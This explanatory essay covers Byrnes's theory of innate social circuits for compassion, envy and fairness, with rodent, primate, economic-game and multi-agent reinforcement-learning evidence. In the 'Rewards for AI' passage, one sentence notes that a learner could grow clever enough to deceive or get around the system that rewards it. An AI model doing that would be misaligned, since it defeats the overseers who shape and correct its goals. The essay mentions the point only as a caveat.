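reward = importance × friend-or-enemy value × other's apparent pleasure

Suppose importance runs from 0 to 1, and the other two quantities run from −1 to 1. Some invented numbers show what the circuit would do:

| Other person | Importance | Friend-or-enemy value | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who is pleased | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
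| An enemy who is pleased | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| An enemy who is upset | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| A pleased neighbor you barely notice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.08 |

The first row is compassion in a broad sense. The second looks a little like envy, though people also envy their friends. The third is schadenfreude, or pleasure at another's misfortune.

This account depends heavily on the friend-or-enemy value, but Byrnes says less about where that value comes from. He expects several innate circuits to contribute. One might raise the value whenever thoughts of a person come with something good. For example, if someone feeds you when you're hungry, you come to like them, and the circuit starts treating them as a friend. A very low value would trigger an attack. He suspects the value comes from two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do.

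He doesn't think a simple product is quite right, because it leaves out the fact that a very intense encounter can be unpleasant in itself, even with someone you like. He also thinks the circuit responds most strongly when the other person is looking at you, which would make people want approval as well as others' happiness.

### Why shared feelings don't guarantee kindness

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* points out that when you win a game with a sudden comeback, you may grin as you picture your opponent's dismay, but beating someone who is trying hard and clearly outmatched can make you feel sorry for them. In both cases you know that the other person is unhappy, and a torturer also needs to know what hurts. In the equation, the sign of the friend-or-enemy value determines whether such knowledge is pleasant.

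Even compassion for a friend can lead to neglect. A friend's suffering produces a negative reward, and helping the friend is only one way to end it. According to *Social drives 1*, people can also stop thinking about the friend, decide that the friend is fine, or come to see the friend as unimportant or as an enemy. They can also stop seeing someone as a person, for instance by focusing on a deformity instead of the face. Each of these responses changes a term in the equation or switches off the "thinking of another person" signal. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He thinks that love, anxiety and the wish for admiration help keep their attention on the friend.

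The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in Boston Review that empathy is a poor guide for people who want to do good. Byrnes agrees that sympathy for one person can come at the expense of others. You might comfort one child by taking something from another, and a circuit that registered only the first child's relief would reward you for it.

### Rats that open doors

Experiments with rats give some evidence that animals help one another selectively. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues put a free rat in an arena for an hour on each of 12 days with another rat trapped in a container that opened only from the outside. All the free rats were white Sprague-Dawley rats, but some of the trapped ones were black-capped Long-Evans rats.

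| Trapped rat | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|
| Cagemate of the same strain | 6 of 8 |
| Stranger of the same strain | 10 of 12 |
| Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Long-Evans stranger, after the free rat had lived with another Long-Evans rat | 8 of 12 |

Two weeks with one Long-Evans rat apparently made most white rats willing to help others of that strain. The researchers then had Long-Evans mothers raise white rats from birth. As adults, 5 of 8 freed Long-Evans strangers, but only 1 of 8 freed a stranger of its own strain. That rat had briefly shared a nest with other white pups after its eyes opened.

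The groups were small, but the pattern fits the idea that rats learn which others count as friends. Rats that didn't open the door also fought more with the trapped rat once it was out. Age may also matter. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, found one that compared age groups, in which adolescent rats helped more readily than adults and didn't discriminate against outsiders.

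It's less clear that the rats cared how the trapped rat felt, since they might just have wanted company. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) taught rats to open the door and then found that they did so more often and more quickly for a cagemate than for an empty container. So the rats weren't opening it only because they liked opening doors, but they may still have wanted company. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and his colleagues reported that rats rarely learned to free a companion if the released rat went into a separate compartment from the start.

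A drug experiment suggests that rats help a trapped rat partly because its plight upsets them. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave rats the anti-anxiety drug midazolam. The treated rats helped less, although they still opened a container to get chocolate. But a simple alarm signal could cause the distress, and the drug might also reduce the rats' desire for company.

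Rats also help each other get food. In 2015, Cristina Márquez and her colleagues gave rats a choice between two arms of a maze. The rat that chose got the same food in either arm, but one arm also gave its partner access to food. The rats mostly chose the arm that fed both of them. They chose it much less often when the partner couldn't show which side it wanted, so they may have been responding to its movements toward the food rather than to any idea of its pleasure. Byrnes says his circuit isn't needed to explain either this experiment or the door experiment. If rats do have the circuit, half of it should make them go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, but he couldn't immediately find evidence that they do.

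### Neurons that respond to another animal's pain

If Byrnes is right, some neurons should respond both to an animal's own feelings and to signs of the same feeling in others. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, looked for such neurons in one of the areas where Byrnes later guessed his second predictor is. They recorded from 17 rats as each watched another rat receive foot shocks. In separate sessions, they caused the watching rat mild pain with a heat laser and played it a tone it had learned to fear.

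The researchers could track 84 neurons through all three sessions. Of these, 59 responded when the rat watched another get shocked, and 28 of the 59 also responded to the rat's own pain. Only 3 of those 28 also responded to the frightening tone, so most of them weren't reacting to just anything bad. A program trained to estimate the intensity of the other rat's shocks from the neurons' activity could also estimate the intensity of the observing rat's own pain. When the researchers temporarily shut down this area in other rats, they froze less while watching shocks but just as much when they heard the tone.

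A simpler explanation is possible because the watching rats had received shocks two or three weeks earlier. Rats that haven't experienced shocks show few signs of distress when they watch others being shocked. The watching rats may have heard their own squeaks during the shocks and learned to associate that sound with pain. The neurons would then be responding to a learned danger signal, much like the tone, though for some reason different neurons respond to each. Carrillo and colleagues also warn that the results might reflect differences in how arousing or attention-grabbing the events were.

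Another of their measurements is relevant to the fading problem. Across the recording sites, the response to the other rat's shocks was smaller in the last five trials than in the first five, while the response to the rat's own pain didn't shrink. This could mean that the brain was learning to ignore other rats' pain, or that the rat was getting bored. A single session also can't show what happens over a lifetime.

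Rats seem to catch feelings from one another, not merely copy what they see. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* points out that rats freeze more overall when they watch a rat that freezes a lot, but not at the same moments, and that they don't copy the jumps of a rat being shocked. However, Byrnes's account needs a further step that these experiments don't demonstrate. An animal that catches another's fear becomes afraid itself, whereas his circuit has to register that the fear belongs to the other animal and may respond to it with pleasure.

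### Watching a fight

Mice may have neurons of this kind in the hypothalamus itself. Yang, Bayless and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression*, recorded from the region where stimulating neurons with light can make a male mouse attack. One mouse watched through a transparent divider while two others fought. Nearly the same neurons were active in the fighters and the spectator. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the smell of pheromones, chemical signals from other mice, triggered the neurons in fighters, while sight triggered them in spectators.

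Results from a second laboratory support the basic finding. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* notes that the original sample of neurons was fairly small. It reports recordings from the same region in which activity built up and persisted both when mice attacked and when they watched an attack.

So information about other animals' behavior reaches an innate circuit for aggression. But struggling mice are easy to see, and a crude detector for that kind of movement might be enough to activate the circuit. The activity could also simply prepare the spectator to fight. Nirao Shah, the senior scientist on the first study, said in Stanford Medicine's *Mirroring aggression* that fights partly serve to show others nearby who is dominant, so spectators have good reason to react. A researcher whom Careaga interviewed for *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a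 Fight* doubted that these were mirror neurons, because most evidence about this part of the hypothalamus concerns producing aggression, not understanding it.

Experience also affects what a spectator does next. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* reports that watching an attack made mice more aggressive only if they already knew the attacker. A detector for struggling mice couldn't produce that difference without information from memory.

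The term "mirror neuron" comes from work on macaque monkeys in the 1990s. Researchers found neurons in the frontal cortex that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched someone else do so. Some of them concluded that monkeys and people understand an action by activating their own plan for performing it. Hickok objected in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009) that no monkey experiment had directly tested this theory and that the evidence from people counted strongly against it. For example, some people who lose the ability to speak after a stroke can still understand speech.

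Byrnes agrees with Hickok and avoids the term. His account doesn't depend on the theory, because the cortex has learned what Zoe's expression means before the innate circuit gets its signal. But Hickok's criticism does apply to anyone who sees a neuron respond to two events and concludes that the animal uses one to understand the other, since a learned association would produce the same recording.

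### What nobody has tested

Byrnes is most confident that innate detectors for other people exist and that short-term predictors extend their reach. He is fairly confident about how attention and learning rates would keep other people's feelings separate from one's own. He calls the compassion / spite circuit much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

Nobody has found the neurons that would signal "thinking of another person." Byrnes guesses that they are in the preoptic part of the hypothalamus, because many neurons there are involved in social behavior. To locate them, he suggests finding an innate face detector in the brainstem, tracing its outputs, and studying each group of neurons it reaches. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help, and he thinks one is years rather than decades away. The friend-or-enemy neurons are also hypothetical, as is the rule that arousal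 multiplies their effect.

The brief loss of attention to one's own body is the part of the proposal that most needs testing, because it lets the circuit distinguish another person's feelings from one's own. Researchers might be able to test for it noninvasively. Each heartbeat produces a small electrical response in the brain that they can measure at the scalp, and this response tends to be larger when people attend to their hearts. If Byrnes is right, it should shrink briefly when someone walks in and makes eye contact, and shrink less when an equally startling object appears.

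## From envy over a cookie to a learned idea of fairness

Even if an innate circuit can register that Alice is pleased, that doesn't explain how Ben comes to think "that's unfair." In 2019, Byrnes proposed that a child learns this through a loop in which an innate reaction teaches the cortex a concept, and the concept then sets off further innate reactions, which teach the cortex more.

### The loop

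In the cookie example, the loop goes like this:

1. Ben has learned what cookies taste like. When he sees that he is getting one, an innate circuit receives a signal that something good is coming.
2. Ben's cortex also works out that Alice, who has two, is even happier. It uses the same model for her feelings as for his own, so the circuit receives a signal about her as well.
3. The circuit responds to the combination, something good for Ben and something better for Alice, with what Byrnes calls jealousy and indignation.
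4. That reaction is a new supervisory signal. The cortex learns to predict it, and gradually forms a concept that covers the situations that cause it.
5. The concept improves Ben's understanding of other people, so the innate circuit receives more informative signals and can produce more complicated reactions.

Byrnes originally placed the innate circuit in the amygdala. He later added a note that he should have written "hypothalamus and brainstem" wherever he had written "amygdala."

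Indignation doesn't belong in the third step, because it depends on an idea of wrongdoing that Ben doesn't have until the fourth. The loop makes more sense if it starts with envy, perhaps mixed with plain anger.

In 2020, Byrnes suggested how a circuit might make the comparison. He thought the cortex sends strong signals when it predicts what is about to happen to oneself, and weaker ones when it imagines, remembers or empathizes. A circuit could issue a negative reward whenever a strong prediction of something good alternates with a weak prediction of something better. The result is envy if the weak signal comes from thinking about Alice, the pain of loss if it comes from a memory of having had more, and the feeling of having missed out if it comes from imagination. One simple rule would explain all three, though envy might then be a side effect of a circuit that evolved for something else.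 Byrnes wasn't very confident in this idea.

Asterisk describes a less contentious loop of the same kind. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit makes babies laugh when they detect a little danger but are otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A predictor trained by that laughter could gradually learn to recognize more abstract situations that also combine slight danger with safety, such as a mildly awkward conversation.

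The loop also requires that something learned can influence the brain's teaching signals, and there is good evidence of this in songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practices it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note comes out closer to or further from the memorized version. Genes can't have specified that particular song, so the bird is judging itself by a learned standard. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. A remembered song is a much simpler standard than a fair share, but the example makes the loop's last step more believable.

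### Cookies, turns and bedtimes

Suppose that on Monday, Alice gets two cookies and Ben gets one. On Wednesday, she has a long turn on the swing and he has a short one. On Friday, she stays up to watch a film while he has to go to bed. These events look and sound nothing alike, but each time someone else gets more of something Ben wants.

A learner could pick this out using the update rule for short-term predictors. Suppose that on each occasion Ben's cortex represents both the topic, such as cookies, and the relation "she is getting more than I am." The innate reaction always has a strength of 1, the learning rate is 0.3, and the predictor adds up the contributions of whatever is present.

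| Episode | Prediction | Error | Gain for each | "More than I am" afterward | Topic afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Swing | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Bedtime | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

If the next argument is about the window seat in the car, the predictor already gives 0.66, although Ben has never been upset about a seat before. Each time he eats a cookie and nobody has more, the link between cookies and the reaction weakens, first from 0.30 to 0.21 and then to 0.15.

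But this example makes the problem too easy by assuming that Ben already has a concept of someone getting more than he does. The rule can only connect a reaction to a concept that the cortex already represents. To form this concept, the cortex has to group a cookie with a bedtime. The reaction could lead it to do so, because a single representation that covers all three episodes would predict the reaction better than three separate ones. Artificial neural networks trained to predict a label often develop shared features in this way. Byrnes's 2019 proposal doesn't explain in any detail how the cortex forms the concept, though this step produces the idea of fairness.

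Ben's week also fits other concepts. Alice was there every time, an adult made every decision, and Ben was always disappointed. He would need more varied experience to rule these concepts out, such as seeing his cousin get more than he does, or seeing Alice get extra spinach, which he doesn't mind.

Even then, he would only have learned to recognize when someone is doing better than he is. He wouldn't learn from these episodes that Alice's bedtime is reasonable if she is three years older, or that she has reason to complain when he gets two cookies.

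Ben could also learn some grievances by mistake. If he thinks Alice has the bigger slice of cake and then sees that the slices are equal, the innate reaction should stop, and the predictor will have an error to learn from. But the innate circuit gets its information about how Alice feels from the cortex, so if Ben wrongly believes she is delighted with something, the circuit has no independent way to check that belief.

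### A formula for envy and guilt

Economists have a formula for how much people mind unequal outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999. For two people, it is:

U = own payoff − α × (how much more the other has) − β × (how much more I have)

U stands for utility, or how good the outcome is for the person overall. The last term is zero for someone who is behind, because they have no lead, and the middle term is zero for someone who is ahead. The number α measures aversion to disadvantageous inequity, which is roughly envy, and β measures aversion to advantageous inequity, which is roughly guilt. Fehr and Schmidt thought that people usually mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

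Suppose Ben can either accept one cookie while Alice gets two, or make such a fuss that nobody gets any. If nobody gets any, his payoff and the difference between them are both 0, so U = 0. If his α is 0.8, accepting gives U = 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so he takes the cookie. If his α is 1.5, accepting gives U = 1 − 1.5 × 1 = −0.5, so he would rather they both had nothing, as he would for any α above 1.

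Keeping both cookies gives Alice a utility of 2 − β, while splitting all three evenly gives her 1.5, so she will share only if her β is more than 0.5.

The formula describes what people prefer but not where the preference comes from. Ben's α could be 1.5 because of a circuit in his hypothalamus, because his parents always divided things equally, or because he has learned that making a fuss gets him a bigger share later.

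The formula also differs from Byrnes's account in what it compares. Suppose Alice dislikes cookies and looks miserable with her two. If the payoffs are numbers of cookies, the formula predicts that Ben will mind as much as before. A circuit that responds to Alice's apparent pleasure, as in Byrnes's account, should leave him less upset. Researchers could test these predictions with children.

### Turning down money

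In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

Real people often reject low offers. Werner Güth and his colleagues published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek and his colleagues combined the results of 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and that responders rejected about 16% of offers. In many experiments, responders reject about half of offers below 20% of the money.

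The formula fits this behavior well. If the players are splitting $10 and the offer is x, the proposer keeps 10 − x, so the responder's utility is x − α(10 − 2x), which is positive only if x is more than 10α / (1 + 2α). Someone with an α of 0.5 will reject anything under $2.50, and someone with an α of 1 will reject anything under about $3.33. However large α is, the responder will accept an even split. Conversely, someone who rejects $2 but accepts $3 has an α between about 0.33 and 0.75.

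The formula does less well in the dictator game, in which the second player has no say. Every dollar given away costs the giver a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the formula predicts that people with a β below 0.5 will give nothing and people with a β above 0.5 will give half. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that most people give between 10% and 50%, but the simple version of the formula can't explain amounts between nothing and half, such as 20%.

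A bigger problem is that people care how an unequal split came about. In 1995, Sally Blount asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. On average they wanted about $2.90 if the other player chose the split, but only about $1.20 if a random device chose it. For any given split, the other player would end up with the same money either way, so envy of the outcome should have been the same. People must therefore reject low offers partly because they are reacting to being treated badly.

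Culture also affects how people play the game. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran it with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered only about 26% on average, and responders rejected just one of 21 offers. Even if everyone has an innate circuit for envy, it doesn't by itself determine how much inequality people will accept from a stranger.

### What happens in the brain

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and his colleagues scanned 19 people as they responded to offers in the ultimatum game. Offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 activated the anterior insula, a part of the cortex that also responds to pain, disgust and other bodily feelings, more than fair offers did. The response was stronger when the unfair offer came from a person than when it came from a computer, and people whose insula responded more strongly rejected more unfair offers. But the insula responds to so many things that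 we can't tell from its activity which emotion people were feeling.

In 2010, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues gave one man in each of 20 pairs an extra $50, then scanned both men while they considered further payments. Brain areas involved in reward, including the striatum, responded more to a man's own payments if he hadn't received the bonus, and more to the other man's payments if he had. So inequality can influence the brain's response to reward even when nobody has a decision to make.

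Experiments that change brain activity are more informative. In 2006, Daria Knoch and her colleagues had 52 men play the ultimatum game and used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right side of the prefrontal cortex in some of them. Those men accepted about 45% of the lowest offers (4 Swiss francs out of 20), even though they still judged them very unfair. Men who received fake stimulation accepted about 9%.

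Katarina Gospic and her colleagues got a similar result in 2011 with oxazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety. It cut the rejection rate from about 38% to 19% and weakened the amygdala's response to unfair offers. People who took it felt the offers were just as unfair as people who took a placebo did.

In both experiments, people could recognize that an offer was unfair without acting on that judgment, which fits Byrnes's distinction between a learned concept and the reaction attached to it. In Knoch's experiment, disrupting the cortex made people more willing to take the money, so at least part of the cortex helps people turn down unfair offers. This counts against a simpler account in which an innate circuit produces anger and the cortex only restrains it.

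None of these studies located an innate circuit for envy. They mostly measured or disrupted the cortex and other areas that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch. All the participants were also adults with decades of experience of sharing, so the studies can show how an adult's sense of fairness works, but not how it developed.

### Artificial agents that dislike inequality

Programmers can test one part of the loop more directly in computer simulations, by giving a learning system a built-in dislike of inequality and seeing what it learns. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this by adding the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the rewards of artificial agents. The agents learned by trial and error in simple five-player video games.

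In one game, Cleanup, the agents earn a point for every apple they eat, but apples stop growing if a river fills with waste. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent does best if the others clean. In the other, Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

Hughes and colleagues compared agents' running totals of reward, in which older rewards count for less. Comparing rewards at each moment would make little sense, because one agent may eat an apple a few seconds before another does. The researchers then tested envy and guilt separately.

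Agents without guilt or envy did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the group ate far more apples. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent that refuses to clean doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little and envy worked better. A single envious agent stopped the others from overeating by fining those that got ahead, but the group lost a huge number of points to the fines.

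When the researchers delayed the extra reward, its benefits disappeared. Overeating does its damage much later, and agents have trouble connecting the damage to its cause. Envy and guilt arrive immediately, so they act as what Hughes and colleagues call an "early warning system." This suggests that evolution might favor such reactions partly because they could teach an animal about consequences that come too late for it to learn from directly.

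Hughes and colleagues also built a game with two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed any apples the richer one hadn't yet eaten. Pressing it earned no apples, so agents without a social reward had no reason to do it, but envious agents pressed it. This is similar to Ben knocking Alice's second cookie onto the floor.

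So a simple reward based on comparison with others can train a learner to share work, punish greed and destroy property. But the programmers told every agent exactly how much reward the others were getting, so they skipped the second step of the loop, in which the learner has to find out how well somebody else is doing.

### Evolving the reward

Hughes and colleagues chose their reward by hand, but Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried to evolve one in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They gave agents a small neural network that converted every player's recent rewards into an extra reward. The agents still learned during their games, and between generations the program copied the more successful reward networks with small random changes.

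When each agent had its own reward network and met partners at random, the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents with no social reward, and only moderately better in Harvest. Selfish networks tended to evolve, because an agent that helped strangers bore the loss itself while everybody shared the benefit.

Two changes made cooperation evolve. One matched cooperative agents with one another. The other gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected networks by how well the whole group did. With shared networks, groups performed as well as those with the hand-designed dislike of inequality, even when partners met at random.

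The evolved rewards differed between Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents apparently only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is closer to kindness than to a dislike of inequality. Harvest seemed to need something more complicated. So the fact that envy or guilt is useful in some situations doesn't mean evolution must have produced it. Wang and colleagues also point out that a reward network shared by a group could represent a cultural norm, so their result doesn't favor genes over culture.

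### Judging others by one's own experience

More recent agents have to work out how others are doing. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated an agent with access to food and a partner that couldn't reach any. Each agent had an energy level that it needed to keep within a healthy range, and an outward "expression" made up of five numbers that depended on that level. The agent with food learned to estimate its own energy level from its own expression, then used what it had learned to estimate its partner's energy level from its partner's expression.

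This resembles Byrnes's 2019 suggestion that people understand others by using a model of their own feelings. But understanding wasn't enough to make the agent share. In one simulated world, the pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent could only perceive its partner's state, and for more than 2,600 when its partner's need also counted, at half weight, as its own. A learner that can read other people's feelings evidently still needs some reward that depends on those feelings before it will share.

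*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) comes closest to the first steps of the loop. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies this model to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. This estimate goes into the Fehr–Schmidt formula, and the agents are never told what the others actually earn.

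The model learns only from the agent's own experience, so it doesn't learn to ignore other agents' rewards. Byrnes's account works only if the brain has a similar safeguard.

In a five-player version of Cleanup, the most productive groups consisted of purely benevolent agents that could see one another's true rewards. They ate 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that disliked inequality and judged others by their own experience produced about 12% less, but each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

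Agents that disliked inequality did worse in this game when they could see the true rewards. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner may be about to get plenty of apples. Agents that strongly disliked being ahead therefore stopped eating. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by also having each agent estimate how much it would earn in future from the other's position. When agents could see only part of the map, that estimate became misleading and cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed.

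Ben could make a similar mistake if he looked only at who has a cookie right now. To judge whether he is worse off, he has to know that his turn is coming.

The agents also had an advantage over Ben, because during training they received a record of exactly what the others saw and did, which a child has to infer. The method assumes that everybody likes the same things. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did, all five still ate about the same number, so those two ended up with about twice the reward. The agents had no way to learn that an apple was worth more to some of them.

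Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how a simple dislike of inequality can go wrong when there are lasting differences between agents. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points for an apple and five earned only 0.5. With the Fehr–Schmidt reward, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under a related reward that also favors equality, the low earners targeted the high earners with a beam that temporarily removed them from the game, because this narrowed the gap.

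Demir and colleagues fixed this by comparing each agent's recent success with its own best and worst results, instead of with the others' raw scores. The low earners then stopped targeting the high earners. But the researchers had to supply this standard, because envy alone didn't lead the agents to it.

Programmers also usually choose the strength of such a reward. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimated it from 40 people who chose between safe and risky payments for themselves and a partner. Agents with the resulting guilt reward chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. The paper refers to a neural basis, but the estimate came from people's ratings of their happiness, not their brain scans. The human estimate was also 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, which is compatible with no guilt at all, so the close match is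 weak evidence about human guilt.

### Fair behavior and the concept of fairness

Byrnes's loop predicts that an innate reaction will lead a learner to form a concept, but the simulations described here measured only what the agents did. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines fairness, as the field usually does, by how agents' returns are distributed. By that standard, agents behave fairly if they end up with similar amounts, whether or not they have a concept of fairness.

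Fair behavior can appear without an innate dislike of inequality or an idea of fairness, so it is a poor guide to whether a learner has the concept. In Zhang, Ou and colleagues' *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), simulated players of the ultimatum game were rewarded partly for fairness, and they made fairer deals when that part of the reward was given more weight. But *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulated players that came to make fair offers without any reward for fairness. This happened when players gave weight to both past experience and future rewards, because responders learned to hold out for better offers.

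A better test would be to train agents to divide apples and then look for a pattern of activity in their networks that indicates when one agent has more than another. Researchers could then check whether the same pattern appears when the agents divide something else, such as turns at a task, and when two other agents are doing the dividing. If Byrnes is right, agents with an innate dislike of inequality should develop a clearer and more general pattern than agents without that dislike.

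Most of these agents probably had little use for such a concept, because they learned to play only one game. Ben has to deal with cookies, swings and bedtimes in the same week. He would have much less to learn if a single idea covered all of them.

### Rewards for AI

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the essay in Asterisk, shares Byrnes's hope that programmers can learn from the brain's innate circuits. He thinks AI researchers have neglected the question of what to reward. He expects the difficulty will be designing a system that develops motives to help others instead of selfish ones, and he suggests comparing these circuits in related species with different social instincts. He wouldn't copy the brain exactly. That seems wise, since envious agents readily turn to fines and sabotage. Both men see limits to the idea. Marblestone says that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself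 might not help people control a superintelligence. In 2020, Byrnes agreed with a commenter that a learner could become clever enough to deceive or get around the system that rewards it.

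## Whether envy is an innate social reaction

Byrnes's loop starts with an innate reaction to someone else's better fortune, but he now doubts that people have one. In 2022, envy was his main example of a social instinct. By July 2024 he had replaced it with the drive to feel liked or admired, and he now thinks envy may have been "a very bad example."

### Envy as frustrated craving

Byrnes's leading hypothesis is that envy is a kind of craving, an anxious frustration that people feel when they badly want something, have it vividly in mind and can't get it. In his example, Sally has a juice box and he doesn't. Watching her drink reminds him of drinking juice, and he is unhappy because he has none. He thinks he could feel the same way looking at an empty shop shelf after the juice-box factory burned down, but he wouldn't call that envy because it wouldn't be directed at anyone. He says he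 could be wrong, and he doesn't know which innate mechanism turns the unmet desire into this feeling.

This account is much simpler than his original recipe for envy. The brain only has to register that juice would be good and that none is coming, not that Sally is happy. His 2020 suggestion was already close to this, since it used a single rule to explain envy, loss and the feeling of having missed out.

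The two accounts make different predictions about Ben. If Alice is delighted with a plate of spinach, which Ben hates, he could be miserable under the original recipe, but not from frustrated craving, because he doesn't want spinach. If she drops her second cookie down a drain, Ben should feel relieved if he was envious, but he would still want a cookie if he was frustrated.

Adults sometimes want other people to have less. In 2001, the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald reported an experiment in which people could pay to destroy other players' winnings, and nearly two-thirds did. Craving what the others had can't easily explain this, since destroying the money left the people who paid with less money too. But some players had received unearned bonuses, so others may have acted out of indignation, and adults have had decades to learn ideas about who deserves what.

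A commenter on one of Byrnes's essays proposed a more direct test, in which people would miss out on something because of another person's choice, bad luck or a general shortage. If envy is basically frustration, people should feel bad in all three cases but become hostile only in the first. Byrnes doubted that such experiments could settle much, because he could easily explain either result. His caution about experiments on adults is fair, but it also means that his theory doesn't yet firmly predict their results.

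### Envying one's friends

The same commenter pointed out a problem with Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding. People often feel a stab of envy when a friend wins an award, even though they like the friend.

The psychologist Abraham Tesser, who studied this kind of envy, argued that someone else's success threatens people most when that person is close to them and succeeds at something they care about being good at. In an experiment he published with Jonathan Smith in 1980, people gave clues to a friend and to strangers in a word game. When the researchers presented the task as just a game, people gave their friends easier clues than they gave strangers. When the researchers said it measured important abilities, people no longer favored their friends and tended to give them harder clues.

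Byrnes replied that the envy comes from craving, not from the circuit. A friend's award makes the idea of winning one vivid, and the frustrated craving is unpleasant. Because the friend seems to be causing that feeling, the friend-or-enemy value shifts toward "enemy." If it shifts far enough, the circuit makes the friend's pleasure unpleasant.

This could explain why closeness makes envy worse. A friend's success is hard to ignore, and it makes success look attainable because friends often have similar backgrounds and abilities. But Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy value can switch back and forth within a second or two, depending on what someone is paying attention to. A value that can change so quickly could fit almost any mixture of warmth and resentment. The commenter said that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went along, and Byrnes acknowledged the danger of making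 up explanations after the fact.

### Cucumbers and grapes

AnimL experiments help separate envy from frustration, because researchers can show an animal better food with or without another animal there to get it. In the best-known experiment, published in 2003, the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal used capuchin monkeys they had trained to swap a small rock for food. Two monkeys sat side by side, separated by mesh, and took turns trading. Capuchins will normally work for cucumber, but they much prefer grapes.

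The main results came from five females, because males hadn't reacted to unequal rewards in preliminary tests. Each female did two sessions of 25 exchanges in each condition, and always got cucumber. Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, gives the share of exchanges they completed:

| Condition | What happened next door | Completed exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner swapped a rock for cucumber | 95% |
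| Inequality | Partner swapped a rock for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner got a grape for nothing | 20% |
| Food control | No partner, but grapes piled up in her place | 55% |

The monkeys refused by keeping the rock or not eating the cucumber, and they sometimes threw one or the other out of the chamber. Videos of an outraged capuchin have made the experiment famous as evidence that monkeys have a sense of fairness.

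But monkeys that could see a pile of grapes and had no partner refused about as often as monkeys whose partner was earning the grapes, as we'd expect if they were frustrated at not getting a grape. Frustration is a harder explanation to apply to the effort control, in which the partner got grapes for nothing. The monkeys refused 80% of exchanges even though the grapes were just as visible, so what the partner had to do for hers seemed to matter. But seeing a partner get grapes for nothing may also make them look easier to obtain, which could intensify a craving.

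In a 2004 reply to critics, Brosnan and de Waal noted that refusals became more common over each session when a partner was getting grapes and less common when the grapes were only visible. This suggests that the partner mattered, although the trend comes from five monkeys. Monkeys may also react only to repeated inequality. Петрова (2026) reported in the Russian magazine N + 1 (*Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости*) that monkeys put up with getting worse food than a companion when this happened only occasionally.

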